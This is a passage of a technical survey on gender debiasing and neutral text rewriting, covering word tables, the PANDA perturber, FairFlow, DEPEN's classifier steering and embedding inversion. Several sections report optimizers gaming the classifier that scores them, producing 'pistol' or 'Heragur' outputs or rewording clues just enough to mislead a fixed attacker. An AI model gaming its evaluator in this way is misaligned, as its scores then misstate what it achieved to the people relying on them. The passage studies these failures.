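|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80.2% | 1.61 | 0.447 | 0.875 |
| Hard debiasing | 88.0% | 0.84 | 0.491 | 0.652 |
| Shin and colleagues | 100% | −0.09 | 0.644 | 0.683 |

The perfect score is limited evidence, because training rewarded gender differences that all point the same way and the test measures much the same thing. In the human ratings, which are better evidence, the new vectors showed less bias than hard debiasing and made slightly more sense, but they made clearly less sense than the original vectors. Using the new vectors in a program that labels parts of speech lowered its F1 score by only about 0.3%.

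These results date from when static embeddings were still common inputs to language software. Even if the debiasing were perfect, static embeddings would still be limited in choosing replacements, because none of the four steps takes a sentence as input.

### Every "seat" becomes a "chair"

The word "contextual" can hide this limit. Nair, Tokas and Kerner (2025), in *A Woman with a Knife or A Knife with a Woman?*, measured whether image-captioning models exaggerate the biases in captions written by people. People use a wider vocabulary than the models, which distorts the comparison. Before comparing, a program therefore replaces each word v in the human captions that is missing from a model's vocabulary V:

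replacement for v = the word in V closest to v, if its distance is below a threshold; otherwise a blank.

Nair and colleagues call this contextual substitution, as opposed to constant substitution, which always inserts the blank. They compared the edited captions with the originals using METEOR, a measure of sentence similarity. Averaged over the vocabularies of 13 captioning models, the score was 0.720 with blanks. With neighbours from two static embeddings, it rose to 0.738 (2.7% higher) for GloVe and 0.743 (3.4% higher) for FastText. Some gain is unsurprising, since a blank contains no information about the missing word.

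The neighbours also preserve differences that matter for measuring bias. If "tire" and "diaper" are both missing, replacing them with blanks makes "changing a tire" and "changing a diaper" identical. In Nair and colleagues' example, the neighbours are "wheel" and "underpants". "Changing underpants" is a poor paraphrase, but the captions stay distinct, so a classifier can still use the difference to guess gender.

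As they describe it, the method replaces all occurrences of "seat" with "chair". This works for an invented caption such as "a cat asleep on a seat", but it turns "a child in the back seat of a car" into "a child in the back chair of a car". The formula uses v and V but not the sentence in which the word appears. Someone could therefore run the search once for every missing word, save the replacements in a table, and produce the same captions without the vectors. The method amounts to a substitution table compiled by machine, so it has the same minimum error rate as any other table. The only context involved is the text from which GloVe or FastText learned the vector for "seat", and training merged all of those sentences into that one vector.

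The table may still be good enough for its purpose. Photo captions mostly name visible things, and a statistic over thousands of captions can tolerate some odd sentences, as can training data. But the threshold must be chosen carefully. Nair and colleagues chose 0.4 for GloVe because lower values left too many blanks and higher ones risked replacing "sleeping" with an unrelated word such as "book". They also warn that the embeddings have their own biases, which can affect the measurement.

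### What the sentence has to supply

*WiC* (Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados, 2018) directly tests whether a representation uses context. Each question gives two sentences that share a word, and a program must decide whether the word has the same meaning in both. A method with one vector per word can only guess, which gives 50% accuracy. *Learning Sense-Specific Static Embeddings using Contextualised Word Embeddings as a Proxy* (2021) reports 50.9% for GloVe. ELMo, an early contextual model, scored only 57.7%.

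A compromise is to store a separate vector for each sense, such as one for "man" as a person and another for the verb. But a program must then read the sentence to choose between them. *Sense Embeddings are also Biased* (2022) found that sense vectors contain stereotypes too.

To choose the right replacement for "man", a program needs a representation of the word that reflects its context, such as its part of speech, whom it refers to and whether sex is relevant. The program also needs a more flexible method than searching for the nearest word, which cannot turn "declared them man and wife" into "declared them married" because that replaces three words with one.

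Even when a word's vector changes with the sentence, it may not change enough to reflect the gender of the person described. Klein, Manna and Vanmassenhove (2026), in *Is She Even Relevant?*, trained a contextual model on 508 Dutch books and gave it sentences like "De vrouw is een loodgieter" ("The woman is a plumber"). They checked whether the job title's vector lay on the male or female side of a gender direction. The side matched the person's gender 82.5% of the time when the job fitted the stereotype, but only 43.7% when it did not. For women in stereotypically male jobs whose titles had no feminine ending, it matched 9% of the time.

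Larger models or other languages may give better results, because this model was small and Dutch job titles without a feminine ending were historically masculine. But a program that relied on these vectors to choose a replacement would usually treat a woman with such a job title as a man, even if "the woman" appeared three words earlier.

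## A rewriter trained on human examples

People can replace "her" correctly in almost any sentence without being able to state the rule they follow. A model trained on enough human rewrites may learn to use context in the same way. In *Perturbation Augmentation for Fairer NLP*, Qian, Ross and colleagues (2022) collected PANDA, a dataset of 98,583 pairs of original and rewritten texts, and used it to train a model they call the perturber.

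### Three stages of human work

A group of 524 crowdworkers produced the rewrites. Each text went through three stages, with a different worker at each:

1. The first worker marked words that reveal a person's gender, age or race.
2. The second chose a category for each marked word. The gender categories were "man", "woman" and "non-binary/underspecified".
3. The third received one marked word and a new category, and rewrote the text so that every reference to that person fitted the new category. Everything else was to stay as close to the original as possible.

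The data contains both swaps and neutral rewrites, and 70% of the rewrites change gender. Each rewrite changes the references to only one person, which a word table can't do. If the woman in "She saw her husband" becomes a man, the result should be "He saw his husband". Workers were told not to turn the husband into a wife.

Qian and colleagues still used a word list to help choose the texts. They compiled 785 terms, including first names, and used a second program to detect other names. They then gave the workers texts with a high share of such words. A story that reveals gender only through its plot would probably never have reached the workers. Words like "surgeon" and "pink" stay unchanged because the aim is to break their association with one gender.

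The list is needed again when the perturber rewrites large amounts of text. A program finds the listed words in a passage, picks one of them and a new category at random, and passes both to the model, which supplies the new wording. An edit can therefore start only at a word on the list.

Four experts audited 300 of the human examples, with two experts checking each. At least one expert found an incomplete or incorrect rewrite in 25.7% of the examples, and both did in about 10%. The most common mistake was missing a pronoun in a long passage, as in "In her second year he neglected his medical studies". One worker made the kind of error expected from find-and-replace, changing the book title *Invisible Victims* to "Invisible Young (18-44)".

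### One input word, several outputs

The perturber is a version of BART, a language model with 406 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Its input is the chosen word, the new category and the full text. BART has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder reads the whole input and computes a hidden state for each word, which is a list of 1,024 numbers that represents the word in context. The decoder then writes the new text one word or word fragment at a time, using the hidden states and what it has written so far.

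At each step, the decoder gives every possible next word a probability. For a text s, a chosen word w and a new category a, the probability of a rewrite with the words r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on is

P(r₁ | s, w, a) × P(r₂ | r₁, s, w, a) × P(r₃ | r₁, r₂, s, w, a) × …

The perturber takes the most probable word at each step. Trying several continuations before settling on one gave no better results.

Qian and colleagues give an example in which "her" needs two different replacements: "unfortunately for her, I recently changed her schedule". The first "her" comes after "for" and the second before a noun, so the encoder gives them different hidden states. After writing "unfortunately for", the decoder might give "him" a probability of 0.97 and "his" 0.02. After "changed", it might give "his" 0.98. (These probabilities are invented.)

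The decoder can also change words other than the chosen one. If it replaces "he" with "they" in "he already is thinking", it can change "is" to "are", even though "already" separates the pronoun from the verb.

A harder example from the tests is "she bent over to kiss her friends cheek before sliding in next to her". (The missing apostrophe is in the original.) The first two pronouns refer to the woman who bends over, and the last refers to her friend.

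The table gives the pronoun that each method used in each of the three places.

| Method | "she bent over" | "her friends cheek" | "next to her" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perturber | he | his | her |
| AugLy | he | him | him |
| TextFlint | she | her | her |

AugLy and TextFlint are rule-based tools. AugLy replaced both instances of "her" with "him", which is ungrammatical for the first, a possessive, and changes the friend's gender in the second. TextFlint changed nothing. The perturber replaced the possessive with "his" and kept the friend a woman.

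The perturber also kept track of people across a whole paragraph. One test combined a question about Queen Victoria with an encyclopedia passage about her life before marriage, and the target category was "man". The perturber wrote "King Victor" in both and changed "an unmarried young woman" to "an unmarried young man". Victoria's mother remained a woman and Albert a man, so the rewritten passage describes Albert preparing for his future role as the king's husband.

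The perturber still makes small errors. When it changed "black" to "Asian" in "A 'black Austin Powers?'", it left the article as "A", while the human writer changed it to "An".

### How much better than rules?

Qian and colleagues used BLEU to compare the three tools' outputs with human rewrites. BLEU measures how many short word sequences a text shares with a reference text, on a scale from 0 to 100. The perturber scored 86.7, AugLy 80.6 and TextFlint 72.3. Turning the perturber's output into the human version would take 5.2 word edits on average, compared with 7.9 for AugLy and 9.3 for TextFlint.

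The comparison favours the perturber because the references are the same kind of human rewrite that it was trained on. Its training data included thousands of examples of how these workers renamed people and how much they changed, while the rule-based tools used no such examples. Some of its advantage may therefore come from matching the workers' habits. The workers did not always agree, and "Queen Victoria" could become "King Victor" or "King Jacob".

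Much of a BLEU score also comes from words that didn't need to change. In the sentence about the friend's cheek, AugLy and TextFlint each match 12 of the perturber's 14 words, ignoring capitalization, even though one made two mistakes and the other changed nothing. The example sentences are better evidence of what context adds, but there are only a few of them.

### Training on the rewritten text

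The perturber's main purpose was to produce training data. Qian and colleagues used it to rewrite the training text of RoBERTa, an existing language model, and trained a new model, FairBERTa, on the result. Unlike in counterfactual data augmentation (CDA), they replaced each original passage with its rewrite to keep the amount of text the same.

FairBERTa was trained on 16 GB and, separately, on 160 GB of text, then tested for bias in several ways. HolisticBias puts descriptions of people into template sentences and counts how often the model treats two descriptions significantly differently. Association tests check whether the model links, for example, male words with careers. CrowS-Pairs measures how often the model prefers the more stereotyped of two sentences.

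| Test | Ideal | RoBERTa, 16 GB | FairBERTa, 16 GB | RoBERTa, 160 GB | FairBERTa, 160 GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HolisticBias, gender | 0% | 36.1% | 19.9% | 40.6% | 35.7% |
| HolisticBias, age | 0% | 42.9% | 38.9% | 36.4% | 41.7% |
| Significant association tests | 0% | 53.5% | 40.0% | 60.0% | 36.7% |
| CrowS-Pairs, gender | 50% | 52.3% | 51.9% | 55.0% | 51.5% |
| CrowS-Pairs, age | 50% | 50.6% | 63.2% | 66.7% | 63.2% |

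All the gender scores improved, but the HolisticBias score fell by 45% with the smaller dataset and only 12% with the larger one. The 160 GB comparison is also less controlled, because it used the published RoBERTa model, while Qian and colleagues trained the other three models themselves. FairBERTa's average accuracy on ordinary language tasks was slightly higher than RoBERTa's at both sizes.

The age results are mixed. Scores worsened on HolisticBias with 160 GB of training data and on CrowS-Pairs with 16 GB. Qian and colleagues suggest that age is harder to rewrite because people express it in so many ways, such as "I was born 25 years ago".

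The experiment shows that rewritten text can reduce gender bias. Because it did not include a model trained on text from AugLy or TextFlint, it does not show whether the perturber's better sentences reduce bias more than a word table would.

### Fluent but false

The perturber's rewrite describes an English king called Victor who complained to Lord Melbourne about living with his mother. The text is coherent and grammatical, but no such king existed. In the audit of PANDA, at least one expert found a changed fact in 44.7% of the human rewrites, and both experts did in about 19%. The perturber was trained on these rewrites, which taught it to make such changes.

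Qian and colleagues accept such changes in research on training data, where an imaginary king may help to weaken stereotypes, but they advise against the method for tasks like detecting misinformation. "King Victor" is easy to spot, but another example changes a headline about Janet Yellen to "Senate confirms John Yellen as chair of US Federal Reserve", which a reader could easily take for real news.

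A rewrite can also change the meaning of a question that names no one. In one example, "How many people lived in Warsaw in 1939?" became "How many women lived in Warsaw in 1939?" The number that answers the original question is wrong for the new one, which is the reverse of the error in the Australian pregnancy document.

CDA assumes that an example's correct label stays the same after a swap. Qian and colleagues describe a case where it changes. "John saw his aunt" does not imply "John saw his uncle", but replacing "aunt" with "uncle" makes the two sentences identical, so the first then implies the second. Such cases seem to be uncommon. An expert labelled 125 rewritten examples and agreed with the original label in 116. Several of the disagreements came from errors in the source data.

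Qian and colleagues suggest adding a program that recognises well-known people, so that the rewriter can leave references to them unchanged. This would prevent changes to sentences about Janet Yellen, but not to sentences about the population of Warsaw.

### When gender should stay

The perturber has no way to determine whether a person's gender matters, because every request names a new category. Its training examples don't teach it to avoid gender changes in passages about biology either. Workers changed a person's gender but left mentions of the body unchanged, and Qian and colleagues kept these examples to include transgender people. By that standard, the swapped sentence about menopause would be acceptable.

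Work on fairness in question answering has begun to test the missing judgement of when to distinguish between groups. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) argues that treating groups identically is sometimes a mistake. Its example is the United States military draft, which applies only to men. A gender-neutral description of that law would be false. The paper's 16,000 multiple-choice questions cover gender, race, religion and other attributes. The right answer distinguishes between groups in half of the questions and treats them alike in the rest.

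Ten language models from 2024 often failed to make the distinction. Two of them scored at least 0.95 out of 1 on existing fairness tests but rarely exceeded 0.75 on the new questions. Telling a model to avoid bias usually made it worse at recognising real differences. For example, a model that had correctly said women were overrepresented in an occupation would then answer that neither sex was.

Wang and colleagues use two measures, and both can be adapted to rewriting:

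- share of necessary gender kept = sentences where gender matters and the rewriter keeps it / all sentences where gender matters
- share of kept gender that was necessary = sentences where gender matters and the rewriter keeps it / all sentences where the rewriter keeps it

Suppose that gender matters in 100 sentences and is irrelevant in another 100, and a rewriter keeps it in 60 of the first group and 20 of the second. It scores 60% on the first measure, the share of sentences where gender matters that keep it, and 75% (60/80) on the second, the share of sentences keeping gender where it matters. A program that never changes anything scores 100% and 50%, so the first measure alone would make it look perfect. Wang and colleagues found a similar conflict when they prompted models to notice differences. The models recognised more real differences but also treated groups differently when they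 shouldn't have.

One possible solution is to have the model judge whether group membership matters before it answers. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, argue that models can often recognise relevant differences but fall back on equal treatment when they must work out the answer at the same time. They asked for the judgement first, then had the model answer with that judgement in view. This method scored best at recognising differences in 28 of the 40 combinations of ten models and four question sets.

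A rewriter could also decide whether gender matters before it changes anything. The evidence for this is indirect, because neither study tested rewriting. Zhang and colleagues also found that correcting a model's first judgement did not always improve its final answer. People may dispute the answers they counted as correct, because their questions depend on value judgements, such as whether a group deserves extra effort to increase its representation in a job.

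*Mind the Inclusivity Gap* (2025) tested language models on translation between English and Spanish, German, Italian or Greek. The models could recognise when neutral wording was appropriate but could not produce it consistently. *Analyzing values about gendered language reform in LLMs' revisions* (Watson, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied how models revise English nouns like "outdoorsman" and found broad evidence that context affects their revisions in the ways it affects people's. This is encouraging but doesn't mean that the revisions are right.

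### Rewriters without human pairs

Human rewrites are expensive, and PANDA covers only English. Tokpo and Calders tried to produce training pairs automatically in 2023, starting from the output of a word table. The table had turned "her Bachelor and Masters of Accountancy" into "his Spinster and Mistresses of Accountancy". It had also changed "Laura" to "Anthony" but left "teaching herself", because "herself" wasn't on the list. Their system repaired such sentences in four steps:

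1. The table swaps the gendered words and names.
2. A language model marks words that look out of place in the new sentence.
3. BART fills the marked gaps with words that fit.
4. A classifier discards sentences whose gender hasn't changed.

They then trained another copy of BART on the repaired pairs. During training, a second network penalised it if its output still suggested the original gender. The rewriter handled "herself" correctly and changed some names that were not in the table.

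It also made unnecessary changes. In one biography, Amy had a Bachelor of Science and a Bachelor of Nursing. The rewriter changed Amy to Frank and kept the first degree, but changed the second to a "Master of Nursing". A reader would notice the table's "Spinster of Nursing" because it is absurd, but might miss this error because the degree is plausible.

A later version, *FairFlow* (Tokpo and Calders, 2024), builds the list of gendered words automatically instead of by hand, starting from the single pair "she" and "he". A classifier learns to distinguish the contextual vectors of these two words, then finds other words whose vectors look similarly gendered. A second network converts each vector into a code that stores gender in its first few numbers, replaces those numbers with the average for the other gender, and converts the result back into a vector. The same word can get different partners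 in different sentences, so the program keeps the most frequent one.

That last step turns contextual vectors back into a substitution table. The system uses the sentence's context again only when the repair steps correct the table's output. The automatic list has sensible pairs like "nephew" and "niece", but it also pairs "human" with "female", as if humans were male by default. For first names, the system still uses the earlier method of matching names by frequency and gender.

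Tokpo and Calders compared FairFlow with a plain word-replacement table on online biographies and reader comments. They measured fluency by perplexity, which is lower for more fluent text. Their bias score is the difference between men and women in how often a classifier trained on the text correctly identifies positive cases, such as toxic comments.

| Text | Method | Perplexity | Gender changed | Bias |
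|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | Word table | 43.5 | 98.6% | 0.055 |
| Biographies | FairFlow | 39.9 | 98.5% | 0.057 |
| Comments | Word table | 76.4 | 79.0% | 0.010 |
| Comments | FairFlow | 64.0 | 70.7% | 0.040 |

FairFlow wrote more fluent text than the plain handmade word list, but the list reduced bias at least as well. Without any rewriting, bias was 0.133 for biographies and 0.120 for comments. It was lowest, at 0.044 for biographies and 0.005 for comments, in a version that combined the handmade list with the repair steps. Repairing sentences therefore seems to help, but building the list automatically seems to reduce the benefit.

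More fluent English can again make a false sentence harder to notice. One biography described a woman who won Miss Earth. Replacing words from the table produced a sentence in which "he" had won Miss Earth and was among the "most beautiful boys of the world". FairFlow changed the title to "Mr Earth" and "beautiful" to "handsome", which removed the clues that the sentence was false.

Newer systems have returned to human-made pairs. *Gender Inclusive Language Generation* (2026) describes a 2026 competition to rewrite text inclusively in English, German, Spanish, Tamil and Kannada. In *Igniters@LTEDI 2026*, Rajendran S, Ramkumar N and Malarselvi R (2026) trained mT5, a multilingual encoder-decoder, for all five languages. They report that it removed gender markers especially well in languages where many words change form.

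Rajeev P and Jagadeeshan (2026), in *IHLC at LT-EDI 2026*, entered only the English part. They fine-tuned a language model with LoRA, which saves compute by training only a small number of added parameters. Their system came third of nine, scoring 80% on each of three measures: removing assumptions about gender, neutral wording, and quality and relevance. A language model did the scoring, with some human checks. The three scores may be identical because the scoring model judged each sentence as a whole, in which case they cannot show whether the system was better at neutrality or at preserving meaning.

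Rajeev P and Jagadeeshan do not compare their system with a word table, so it is unclear how many of the test sentences needed context. Their example of the task, changing "fireman" to "firefighter", needs only a word table.

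## Neutral rewriting guided by a sentence's hidden representation

Two systems from 2021 and 2022 learned to rewrite text without examples of human rewrites. Both use a classifier that classifies text as neutral or not. They mask the words that reveal gender and choose replacements using a hidden representation of the sentence. Both run on small, old language models, and chatbots can now write neutral text on request. But the two systems show what can go wrong when a classifier is used to define what counts as neutral, which is still a problem for newer systems.

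### Filling a gap without losing its meaning

Tokpo and Calders (2022), in *Text Style Transfer for Bias Mitigation using Masked Language Modeling*, use the example "The event was kid-friendly for all the mothers working in the company". If a program deletes "mothers" and has a language model fill the gap, the model may write "children". That word is neutral and grammatical, but the sentence would then mean that children work in the company. The right replacement is "parents", but deleting "mothers" removed the word that pointed to it.

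Other systems compress the whole sentence into one vector and write a new sentence from that. The vector keeps some trace of "mothers", but it also loses details that had nothing to do with gender. Tokpo and Calders combined the two approaches in four steps:

1. A classifier predicts whether the sentence is biased. A tool called LIME then estimates how much each word influenced the prediction, and the program blanks out every word with a weight above 0.1.
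2. BERT, a language model that learns by guessing hidden words, computes a vector of 768 numbers for each gap from the words around it.
3. A second copy of BERT reads the original sentence with nothing hidden and averages its word vectors into a single content vector. Training strips the signs of bias from this vector.
4. The program takes a weighted average of each gap's vector and the content vector, and a final layer turns the result into a word.

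No step needs a list of gendered words. LIME scores each word in the context of its sentence, so the program can blank out a word in one sentence and keep it in another.

### Two goals in one score

The content vector has to keep the sentence's meaning but not its bias, and training balances these goals in one formula. Let z be an ordinary vector for the original sentence and ẑ the content vector. For one sentence, training minimises

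(1 − λ) × (cos(ẑ, z) − 1)² − λ × log P(neutral | ẑ).

The cosine cos(ẑ, z) equals 1 when ẑ and z point in the same direction, so the first term penalises lost content. P(neutral | ẑ) is the probability that a bias classifier assigns to "neutral" given ẑ, so the second term penalises remaining bias. Tokpo and Calders set λ to 0.5.

The two penalties are not evenly balanced, because they grow at different rates. A content vector with a cosine of 0.9 and a 0.8 probability of being neutral scores about 0.117, while one with a cosine of 0.6 and a probability of 0.95 scores about 0.106. Training minimizes this score, so it favors the second vector, even though that vector has moved much further from the original meaning.

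The final layer has a similar pair of goals. It practises on neutral sentences with some words hidden, and minimises

−(1 − γ) × log P(hidden word) − γ × log P(neutral | finished sentence).

Here γ is 0.3. The first term rewards restoring the right word, and the second rewards a sentence that a classifier labels as neutral. Training makes small adjustments, but "mothers" can't change into "parents" by a small amount, so during training the classifier receives a blend of the candidate words, weighted by their probabilities.

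### "Women" becomes "muslims"

For the main test, Tokpo and Calders used online comments from the Jigsaw dataset. They counted a comment as biased if its human-assigned gender label was at least 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. This definition is loose, since it includes comments like "i hope the man learned his lesson to slow down and buckle up".

The table compares their system with two of the five competing systems and with a version that has no content vector. A separate classifier, which was 85% accurate, labeled the outputs as neutral or not. The content score, which has a maximum of 100, measures how similar the sentence vectors are before and after rewriting.

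| Text | Judged neutral | Content score | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original comments | 0.08% | 100 | 12.5 |
| Delete and refill | 92.3% | 97.47 | 363.6 |
| Whole-sentence vector | 83.7% | 95.60 | 795.6 |
| Tokpo and Calders | 88.1% | 99.71 | 76.8 |
| Same, without content vector | 93.4% | 99.69 | 98.9 |

The full system kept more content than the other systems and its output was far more fluent, although the output's perplexity was still six times that of the original comments. Adding the content vector made the output more fluent, but the share judged neutral fell by five points and the content score barely changed.

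The sample sentences show a larger difference. One comment begins "if there was an article disparaging women as idiots". The full system changed "women" to "them", which is vague but harmless. Without the content vector, the system changed it to "muslims", so the sentence is now about a different group of people. A gender classifier can still count this as a success because the new sentence doesn't mention gender, and the sentence can also get a high content score because most of its words are unchanged.

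In the comment about the careless man, the full system replaced "man" with "driver". No table of one-for-one replacements would list that pair, but "driver" fits a sentence about slowing down. However, the output still contains "his lesson", so the driver's gender is as clear as before.

### "Pistol" as a disguise

In a second experiment, the system rewrote women's reviews of restaurants and other businesses to look as if men had written them. A classifier labeled 43.2% of the outputs as written by men, compared with 17.8% of the originals. Without the content vector, the figure rose to 84.2%, while the content score fell from 99.05 to 96.62.

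In an earlier version of the paper, Tokpo and Calders explain that the high figure arose because the system without a content vector had mostly learned to replace words associated with women with a single word, "pistol". These outputs scored well even though the classifier that scored them was not the one used in training. Two classifiers trained on similar reviews can make the same mistakes, so using a second one is only a partial check.

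Even the full system changed facts. It turned "my boyfriend ordered a beer" into "my wife ordered a beer", which assumes that the male reviewer is straight and married. It also changed "worth the extra money to stay here" to "worth the damn money to eat here". The reviewer now swears, presumably because the training data associated swearing with men, and a hotel seems to have become a restaurant. Tokpo and Calders left human evaluation to future work, so the experiments don't show how often readers would notice such changes.

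### Steering towards a coin toss

The other system, DEPEN (Detect and Perturb to Neutralize), came out in 2021. Zexue He, Bodhisattwa Prasad Majumder and Julian McAuley tested it in two settings. In one of them, graduate admissions, a rewritten text should still show whether the candidate is qualified but not reveal sensitive attributes such as gender.

DEPEN first detects and masks the sensitive parts of a text, which depend on context. For instance, "beautiful" may reveal gender in "beautiful person" but not in "beautiful work". DEPEN's case studies also include a rule-based system that misreads "children". To use an invented example, that word may hint at gender in "she stayed home with her children", but it describes a doctor's work in "treats children with asthma".

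DEPEN then writes new text for the gaps. Tokpo and Calders use their classifier to train the rewriter, but DEPEN uses one while it is writing. Its goal is an even split: the classifier should give every value of the attribute the same probability. For two genders, let q be the predicted probability that the text is about a woman. A standard way to measure the distance from an even split is

L = −½ log q − ½ log(1 − q),

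which is smallest when q is 0.5.

The method for reaching that goal comes from Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019), in *Plug and Play Language Models*. A language model stores vectors for the words it has read and written so far, and uses them to choose the next word. Together these vectors form the history, H. The method leaves the model itself unchanged and adds a small correction, ΔH, to the history. Before each new word, the program does the following:

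1. It runs the classifier on the current hidden states to get q.
2. It calculates the gradient, which is the direction in which a small change to the history would increase L fastest.
3. It moves the correction a short distance the opposite way.
4. It repeats this a few times, then lets the model choose the next word from the corrected history.

With DEPEN's goal in place of the original one, and in its simplest form, the third step is

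ΔH ← ΔH − α × (gradient of L) / (length of the gradient),

where α is the step size. Dathathri and colleagues usually took 3 to 10 such steps per word.

Suppose the history is two numbers, (2, 1), and the classifier uses only the first. A value of 2 gives q = 0.88, so the text seems to be about a woman. With a step size of 0.5, one step moves the history to (1.5, 1) and lowers q to 0.82. After four steps the history is (0, 1) and q is exactly 0.5. The second number, which stands for the rest of the meaning, hasn't changed, though real models rarely separate gender from the rest of the meaning so neatly.

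### How "Her" became "Heragur"

In one of DEPEN's outputs, an accidental "Her" became "Heragur", a name that doesn't exist, probably because language models write in fragments that can be shorter than a word. After "Her", the classifier predicts "woman" more strongly. The program cannot delete the fragment, but it can add "agur", which turns the pronoun into a string that is unlikely to have appeared in the classifier's training data.

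A classifier can give a 50% probability because the text contains no evidence of gender, clues that cancel out, or words the classifier doesn't recognise. The formula for L gives all three cases the same score. An optimiser that uses only this score can't distinguish a meaningful neutral sentence from a meaningless one, and will take whichever is closer. "Pistol" and "Heragur" are both results of this kind.

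Dathathri and colleagues had warned that their method, if left unchecked, soon produces unrealistic text that fools the classifier. They added two safeguards. One penalises corrections that move the model's predictions far from its normal ones. The other chooses the next word by combining the steered and normal probabilities:

final probability ∝ (steered probability)^g × (normal probability)^(1 − g), with g usually between 0.8 and 0.95.

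This safeguard is fairly weak. If the steered model gives an odd fragment a probability of 0.2 and the normal model gives it 0.0001, the result with g at 0.9 is about 0.09 before rescaling. The normal model's very low probability only cuts the fragment's chance by about half.

Even when fooling a classifier produces no visible nonsense, the encoding can still contain the information that was meant to be removed. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, trained a network to encode tweets in a way that stopped a classifier, trained alongside it, from predicting the author's race. The classifier's accuracy fell to 49%, no better than guessing. They then froze the network and trained a new classifier of the same design on the same encodings, which reached 56%. For gender, the new classifier's accuracy was 58.5%, barely below the 60.1% for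 encodings that nobody had tried to neutralise.

### From gradients to written feedback

Later systems kept parts of both designs. In FairFlow, Tokpo and Calders kept masking and refilling as a repair step but dropped the content vector. They also found that ChatGPT wrote good gender-swapped text without training examples, though at a higher cost. It tended to leave the names of public figures unchanged, which they note can help keep a text factual.

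In *Controlled LLM Decoding via Discrete Auto-regressive Biasing*, Pynadath and Zhang (2025) still steer with gradients but search over actual words instead of hidden states. They found that many earlier methods struggled to balance fluency with the constraint, even after careful tuning. Other researchers edit the activations of current models directly, as You and colleagues do with individual neurons.

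The idea of writing against a classifier has changed most. *Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers* (Staab, Vero et al., 2024) replaces the classifier with a language model that infers personal details about a text's author and explains each inference. A second language model uses the explanation to remove the clues. Repeating this for three rounds cut the share of correct inferences from 66.3% to 45.3%. In one example, the first round removed direct references to the author's sex, and the second removed subtler clues in the choice of words. A person can check each edit against the written explanation, which a gradient doesn't provide.

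Written instructions can also rule out specific mistakes. *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (2026) includes a prompt that allows "my husband and I" to become "my partner and I" but not "my wife and I". The rule to generalise without inventing anything would also forbid the change from "boyfriend" to "wife".

The failure behind "Heragur" persists, though. In *GRASP*, Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh (2026) trained a small language model to hide eight personal attributes, including gender. In one version, the model was rewarded when a fixed attacker model guessed wrong, and it learned to keep the clues but reword them just enough to mislead that attacker. On texts that reveal personal details indirectly, a stronger attacker still inferred 43.0% of the attributes correctly. The figure fell to 37.7% when training penalised any confident guess by the attacker,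 right or wrong, because the model then had to delete the clues.

Deleting clues also deletes content. When that system hid the most, the attacker's accuracy on gender in these texts fell from 100% to 50%, but the score for preserved meaning was only 0.36 out of 1. (If half the authors were women, a coin toss would also be right 50% of the time, so the figure doesn't prove that gender still leaked.)

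*Look Twice before You Leap* (Duan, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) found that some of this damage is unnecessary, because small models often remove harmless details that the attacker has wrongly flagged as clues. The paper adds a third step, in which the model checks whether each supposed clue is real before anyone acts on it. With Llama 3 8B, this raised the meaning score from 3.5 to 7.1 out of 10, while the attacker's success rate rose only from 19.5% to 21.3%. In 250 blind comparisons, people preferred the checked version 88.4% of the time and the unchecked one 3.6%. In a human review, the check caught 95% of the real clues, but about four in ten of the clues it accepted were false alarms.

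## Editing the vector of a whole passage and decoding it back into text

Writing a new text from a single vector usually loses details, which is why Tokpo and Calders kept most of the original words and refilled only the gaps. In 2023, however, researchers managed to recover many short texts word for word from one vector. Avitan, Cotterell and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Method for Generating String Counterfactuals*, used this advance to change the gender of a whole biography in three steps:

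1. An encoder called GTR-base computes a vector for each part of the biography and averages them into one vector of 768 numbers.
2. A formula edits the gender in that vector.
3. A decoder searches for a text whose vector is close to the edited one.

For a biography s, the result is

s′ = decode(edit(encode(s))).

In one illustration, the original biography describes a woman with an undergraduate degree from Emory University and a law degree from Houston. The decoded text describes a man and gets every pronoun right, including each "her" that had to become "his". But it swaps the universities, so the man has a law degree from Emory. A substitution table could not have made that mistake, because it changes only the words on its list. The decoder generates the whole biography again, so any word can change.

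### Recovering a text from its vector

The decoder comes from Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023), in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, who were studying privacy. Many companies store vectors of documents with outside services, and Morris and colleagues wanted to know whether someone who obtained the vectors could read the documents. Nobody can try every possible text, so their method guesses and then corrects itself:

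1. A language model turns the target vector into a first guess at the text.
2. The encoder computes the vector of that guess.
3. A second language model reads the guess, its vector, the target vector and the difference between the two vectors, and writes a corrected text.
4. The program repeats steps 2 and 3 until the vectors are close enough or it reaches a set number of rounds.

On passages of 32 tokens (words or parts of words), none of the program's first guesses exactly matched the original text. After 50 rounds of correction, 40.6% did. When the program also kept several candidate corrections in each round and continued with the best ones, 92% matched exactly.

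Longer texts are harder to recover exactly. With vectors from an OpenAI encoder, the method recovered 60.9% of passages of about 32 tokens but only 8.0% of passages of about 81 tokens. Inexact reconstructions can still preserve details of the original. On short clinical notes, the method recovered 26% of the notes exactly but 89% of the patients' full names.

The same method can also recover text from the vectors of newer encoders. Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, used a version that needs less computation, with at most five rounds and one candidate, on texts of 60 to 80 characters. Ignoring capital letters, they recovered 24.5% of general instructions from vectors by a more recent OpenAI encoder and 11.1% from vectors by GTR-base, the encoder used in the biography experiments.

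Avitan and colleagues trained their own decoder on biographies cut to 64 tokens and ran 20 rounds of correction. At that length, decoding is likely to change some detail in many texts even when the vector is unedited. An edited vector also may not correspond exactly to any text, in which case the decoder can only produce a text whose vector is close to it.

### Three ways to edit gender

The three edits are easiest to compare on vectors with one number. Suppose men's biographies average 2, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 1, and women's average −1, with a standard deviation of 2. The biography to edit is a man's, with a value of 3.

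The first edit, LEACE, erases gender. It comes from Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, and its target is linear classifiers, which make a prediction from a weighted sum of the vector's numbers. Belrose and colleagues proved that standard training cannot make such a classifier better than one that ignores the vector if, and only if, both groups have the same average vector. LEACE makes the averages equal while changing the vectors as little as possible:

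edited x = x − W⁺PW(x − μ).

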